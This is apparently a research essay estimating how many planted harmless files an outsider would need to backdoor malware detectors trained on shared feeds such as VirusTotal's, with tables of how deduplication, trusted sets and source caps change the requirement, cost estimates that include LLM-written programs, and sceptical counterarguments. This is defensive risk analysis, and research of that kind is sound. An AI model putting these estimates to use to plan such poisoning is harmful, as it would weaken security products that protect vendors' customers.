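An outsider who knows which features a neural-network detector uses could plausibly supply enough harmless files to backdoor it. Even if the detector trained on a feed as large as VirusTotal's, a few hundred files a week might be enough. A decision-tree detector trained on the same feed would probably require tens of thousands a week, which is a much less plausible number for an outsider to supply. Both estimates depend on quantities that nobody has measured at a real vendor.

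### Building the estimate

With a random draw, the outsider's expected class rate is the planted share of the goodware that survives filtering. Suppose that G genuine files arrive, and that a planted file is r times as likely to survive as a genuine one. To reach a class rate c, the outsider has to plant

P = cG / (r(1 − c)).

For example, a filter that passes 10% of planted files and 90% of genuine ones divides r by nine, so the outsider needs nine times as many planted files.

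The table gives the inputs for a vendor that takes its Windows goodware from VirusTotal's feed.

| Input | Central value | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New files a day | 1.03 million | 1.0–1.5 million | Measured in late 2021, assumed to hold since |
| Share with no detections | 53% | 50–53% | Measured over about a month |
| Windows programs among those | 66% | 33–80% | Inferred from mostly flagged files; range assumed |
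| Required class rate | 0.01% or 2% | 0.01–8% | Measured on benchmarks, assumed to hold for a vendor |
| Relative survival, r | 1 | 0–1.2 | Assumed, with filter tests as a guide |
| Selection | Random | – | Assumed |

The Windows share is the least reliable of the volume figures because the 50% for files with no detections comes from a cruder comparison by van Liebergen and colleagues. They saw 515,000 new files a day when they collected only flagged files, and about twice as many once they collected all files.

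The value of r ranges from zero to about 1.2. It is zero for triggers that an isolation forest catches every time, and about 1.2 if every planted file passes the filter that Dolejš and colleagues built while some genuine files fail it.

Multiplying the central values gives about 360,000 new Windows goodware files a day, or 2.5 million a week. An outsider would need roughly 51,000 surviving files a week to make up 2% of the goodware class, the rate in Severi and colleagues' main attack on LightGBM. About 250 would be enough to reach the 0.01% that Tian and colleagues used against a neural network.

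At the extremes of the three volume inputs, the vendor would receive between 170,000 and 640,000 such files a day. The outsider would need 24,000 to 91,000 files a week to reach 2%, or 120 to 450 a week to reach 0.01%. The number required therefore varies about fourfold across the volume estimates and 200-fold between the two attacks.

### How the answer moves

The next table changes one part of the pipeline at a time and keeps everything else at its central value. The 8% column represents the least informed attacker in Severi and colleagues' study, who hid only about 40% of marked malware even at that rate.

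| Pipeline | Needed each week | 0.01% | 2% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, no other controls | Files | 250 | 51,000 | 220,000 |
| One file kept per near-duplicate group, planted files in groups of 20 | Files | 5,000 | 1 million | 4.4 million |
| One file kept per structural hash | Structurally different programs | 10 | 2,100 | 9,000 |
| At most 15 files per source | Sources | 17 | 3,400 | 15,000 |
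| Half of the goodware from a trusted set | Files | 500 | 100,000 | 480,000 |
| Nine tenths from a trusted set | Files | 2,500 | 630,000 | 10 million |
| One-year window, outsider active all year | Files | 250 | 51,000 | 220,000 |
| One-year window, outsider active for four weeks | Files | 3,300 | 880,000 | Impossible |

Duplicate removal can increase the number of files the outsider has to produce. If the planted files come in groups of 20 duplicates and only one from each group is kept, reaching 2% would take a million files a week, about a seventh of the new files VirusTotal received weekly in late 2021. If every planted file is different, it would still take 51,000 a week.

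The outsider needs only 2,100 programs in the structural-hash row because keeping one file per hash also removes most of the genuine files, but each program would need a structure that no other file shares. That figure is based on goodware repeating as often in a week as VirusTotal's Windows files did over a whole year, when only 4% of them had distinct values of VirusTotal's vhash. This probably overstates how many genuine files would be removed, so the outsider would likely need more than 2,100 programs.

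The cap applies before the vendor draws its sample, and the row's figure is calculated as if the cap removed no genuine files. If the cap removed half of the genuine files, 1,700 sources would be enough to reach 2%.

If a fraction t of the goodware is a trusted set from sources the outsider can't reach, an outsider who needs a share c of all the goodware must supply c / (1 − t) of the rest. When t is 90%, an outsider who needs 2% must supply 20% of the rest. When t is above 98%, the same attack can't succeed. But Severi and colleagues describe vendors' vetted sets as small, so lower values of t may be closer to practice.

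The effects of these controls also multiply. If a vendor took half its goodware from a trusted set, removed near-duplicates and capped each source at 15 files, an attacker who needed a 2% poisoning rate would have to supply about 100,000 dissimilar programs a week from 7,000 sources. An attacker who needed only 0.01% would have to supply 500 a week from 34 sources.

If the training window is a year long, an attacker who stays active throughout needs the same number of files per week, or about 13,000 in total for a 0.01% share and 2.7 million for 2%. If the vendor draws equally from every week, an attacker active for only four weeks has to reach 13 times the target share during those weeks. For an 8% attack, that would be more than 100% of the files drawn from those weeks. The calculation assumes that planted files from different months work together as well as files planted all at once. Dolejš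 and colleagues tested only a single round of poisoning and leave poisoning over several rounds to future work.

All of these figures also assume that the number of files an attacker needs grows in proportion to the training set, which is unsettled. If a fixed number is enough, the yearly totals fall sharply. A vendor that trained on all 131 million of the year's goodware files could be vulnerable to 30 files with a neural network, or 6,000 with LightGBM. If it drew five million of them at random, the outsider would need about 800 files in the pool for the neural network, or 160,000 for LightGBM. That difference is larger than the effect of most of the controls in the table.

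### Four kinds of training set

The same method gives very different totals across data sources. The table's low requirement is 0.01% of the goodware for Windows and 0.08% for Android, where Tian and colleagues used 100 apps among 120,000.

| Setting | Period | Surviving files, low requirement | Surviving files, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark built from public uploads, modelled on EMBER2024 | 1 year | 130–20,000 | 27,000–4 million |
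| Vendor relying on VirusTotal's feed, Windows only | 1 year | 6,000–23,000 | 1.3–4.8 million |
| Vendor relying on telemetry | About 1 month | 4,000–70,000 | 0.8–14 million |
| Android set drawn from AndroZoo | 4 years | 200–7,300 | 5,000–180,000 |

For a benchmark built from public uploads, the range is wide because the size of the pool is unknown. The low figures apply if the pool barely exceeded the quotas, and the high ones apply if it held every undetected file VirusTotal received.

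Joyce and colleagues set the quotas by availability, so scarce file types may be nearer the low end. For Linux programs, 2% could mean as few as five files a week if there were few spare candidates, or about 310 if such programs were as common among undetected files as in the feed as a whole. An outsider could therefore reach the required rate for a small file type in a benchmark built this way, but would have to start before the builders finished collecting.

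If a vendor relies on a shared feed, an outsider would have to supply 6,000 to 23,000 dissimilar harmless programs in a year to meet the low requirement, which is a large but conceivable project. To reach 2%, the outsider would have to supply millions. The largest malware families have made up more than 2% of the malware class, but no publisher of harmless software is known to have supplied that share of the harmless class.

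**A vendor relying on telemetry and vetted goodware.** The high figures count all of the roughly 685 million files that raised no alert in a month of telemetry. The low figures count only the 6% or so that would remain if the vendor ignored programs found on a single device. Under that rule, an attacker would need fewer files, but each would have to appear on several customers' computers, which is probably a greater obstacle than the number of files. Using goodware from a vetted set raises the requirement further, as the previous table shows.

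Telemetry may hold only records of programs, and vetted software alone might not be enough either. Tian and colleagues consider training only on goodware with a traceable origin, but argue that detectors need so much data that developers may have to accept the risk.

**A set drawn from AndroZoo.** The high figures are based on a random draw from the 8.8 million files added between 2017 and 2020. The low figures are based on a set with equal numbers of apps from five stores, where the outsider publishes in one that has only 50,000 eligible files. An outsider needs the fewest files for a 2% attack in this setting because the pool is small and the researcher's sampling can increase one publisher's share. The attack would also harm fewer people, since most such sets train research models rather than commercial products.

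### What the files would cost

Papers on these attacks give the number of files used, but almost never the price. If a programmer needed a day to write each distinct program, the 13,000 files needed to reach 0.01% for a year would take about 50 programmer-years of work. The 2.7 million needed to reach 2% would take more than 10,000. On that assumption, only the smaller attack looks possible, and only for a large organisation.

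Language models now write working programs with little supervision, so each program costs far less than a day's wages. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that such models could significantly change the economics of attacks carried out for profit. There appears to be no published figure for the cost of producing thousands of dissimilar harmless programs. If we assume each costs between 10 cents and $10, 13,000 programs would cost between $1,300 and $130,000, and 2.7 million would cost between $270,000 and $27 million.

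The similarity of the programs may limit an attacker more than their price. Programs that one model writes and one set of tools compiles could share enough structure for a vendor to treat them as near-duplicates. Nobody appears to have measured what fraction of AI-written programs would pass a check for near-duplicates. If one in 20 did, the costs above would be 20 times higher.

Poisoning is much cheaper in some other fields. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, puts the price of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image collection, at about $60. That attack works because the collection is a list of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the builders have checked it. A malware vendor stores the file itself and identifies it by its hash, so an attacker can't swap the content later.

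The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) similarly suggests that poisoning a general-purpose model could take far fewer resources than defending one. Web text is easier to produce than working software that passes dozens of antivirus scanners, so attackers may have less of an advantage against malware detectors.

### How much can the attacker know and reach?

Severi and colleagues call crowdsourced threat feeds a "natural attack injection point". They argue that the files are very difficult to screen because of their volume and the need for specialised staff and tools. Their tool for marking Windows programs was hard to build, but they think a determined attacker could build one and reuse it in many campaigns.

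Suciu and colleagues warn that overestimating what attackers can do gives a misleading picture of the danger. They describe an attacker by which features and learning algorithm the attacker knows, which training files the attacker can see, and which features the attacker can change. An attacker who can change only some of the features may have to plant more files.

This objection applies to careless assumptions, not to poisoning itself. Suciu and colleagues designed a clean-label attack under these limits that worked on four applications and got past existing defences. It makes a model misclassify one chosen file and isn't a general backdoor. They found that an earlier evasion attack, an alternative to poisoning that alters a file without touching the training data, also became less effective when the attacker knew less.

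The estimated requirement is low largely because it assumes that the attacker knows the feature set. Tian and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that some features are so useful for recognising malware that any developer is likely to include them. An attacker who was unsure could try several guesses at the feature set, but each guess would need its own planted files, so five guesses would raise the requirement from 250 files a week to 1,250.

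*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports a survey of 271 practitioners, of whom 72% said that outsiders could not access their training data and 7% said that it was public. But outsiders can still supply data that they cannot access. Among the practitioners who said outsiders had no access, 47% used no data from public sources, while 10% took more than three quarters of their data from them. Malware vendors that depend on shared feeds resemble that 10%.

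The survey's criticism of excessive poisoning rates also applies less to malware research than to computer vision. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers in the survey, the attacks altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Most of the attacks on malware detectors discussed here poisoned 2% or less.

*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) is similarly sceptical about poisoning attacks on language models. It argues that researchers haven't justified assuming that attackers can reach the training data, because developers clean and guard it. Cleaning is a weaker objection when the planted files really are harmless.

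### Is evasion simply cheaper?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that a real attacker will choose the cheapest method that works. Anderson also helped build EMBER, so the argument comes from a team that knows malware detection. They found no incident in the AI Incident Database that involved the mathematical attacks common in research. They then examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector had been uncertain about. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and a smaller group that the team inspected used tricks known for decades.

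This evidence is about evasion, mostly of phishing detectors, so it can't show how often anyone poisons a malware detector. When the team asks in its slides whether real attackers use gradients, it answers "We cannot prove it (yet)". The team's point about cost is more directly relevant. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

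Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) make the strongest sceptical case in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They rate poisoning as "unrealistic" for attackers with little or partial knowledge, and as "impractical" for those with full knowledge, because those attackers probably have easier ways to do harm. For malware, they point to packing, a cheap and widely available way to disguise a program's contents. An attacker who can get past antivirus products by packing has little reason to spend a year planting files.

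Raff and colleagues base these ratings on their own judgement, and they found no real-world poisoning by attackers with limited knowledge among the cases they reviewed. But outsiders have tried to poison security products when they expected to benefit, as in the attacks on Microsoft's training data and Gmail's spam filter, though neither was a clean-label backdoor.

Raff and colleagues' recommendation to sign each file and its label cryptographically would also do little here. A signature reveals any later change, but an outsider's file is already poisoned when the vendor signs it. They acknowledge that someone could still poison the source, but say that this would affect only new data and that the vendor could return to an earlier version, which the vendor would do only if it noticed the attack.

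Severi and colleagues' answer to the argument from cost is that one backdoor can hide many pieces of malware, possibly from several vendors' detectors. Evasion may have to start again for each new file. If a backdoor costs B to plant, adding its trigger costs b per malware file, and ordinary evasion costs e per file, the backdoor is cheaper once the attacker releases more than

B / (e − b)

files. Suppose planting costs $100,000. If the trigger saves $10 per file, the backdoor pays for itself after 10,000 files. If packing is so cheap that the saving is only 10 cents, it takes a million.

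The comparison leaves out several advantages of evasion. The backdoor doesn't work until the vendor has labelled the planted files and retrained the detector, which may take months. The attacker may have to test the finished product to learn whether enough files got in. Other defences may still catch the marked malware, and a single discovery could expose all the planted files. Packing works immediately and doesn't depend on one vendor's training process.

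Criminals who want quick returns therefore have good reasons to prefer evasion. A government that wants lasting access to its targets and can wait a year might choose differently. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* lists money, espionage and national security among the motives for attacks. Such a government may care less about spending a few thousand dollars, or even a few hundred thousand, than about whether the method works. Governments like this are also the attackers most likely to have learned which features a vendor uses.

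### What practitioners worry about

Surveys give only weak evidence about how seriously companies take the threat. Apruzzese and colleagues say that security practitioners have not prioritised defences against these attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, while most attack research is about evasion. Both can be true, since a company may rank poisoning first among attacks on its models and still spend its money on ordinary security.

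In the newest survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues questioned only 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a security background were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. No recent survey appears to have asked anti-malware vendors how much of their goodware comes from strangers.

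A vendor can still estimate how common attacks must be for a defence to be worthwhile. In Raff and colleagues' model, if all errors are equally harmful and the defence stops every attack, it is worthwhile when the share of examined files that are attacks exceeds the accuracy lost divided by the detector's original accuracy. Tian and colleagues' defence raised the false alarm rate by 0.26 percentage points. If nearly all examined files are harmless, that defence would be worthwhile once about one file in 380 was marked malware. If missing one such file were 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold would fall to about one in 38,000.
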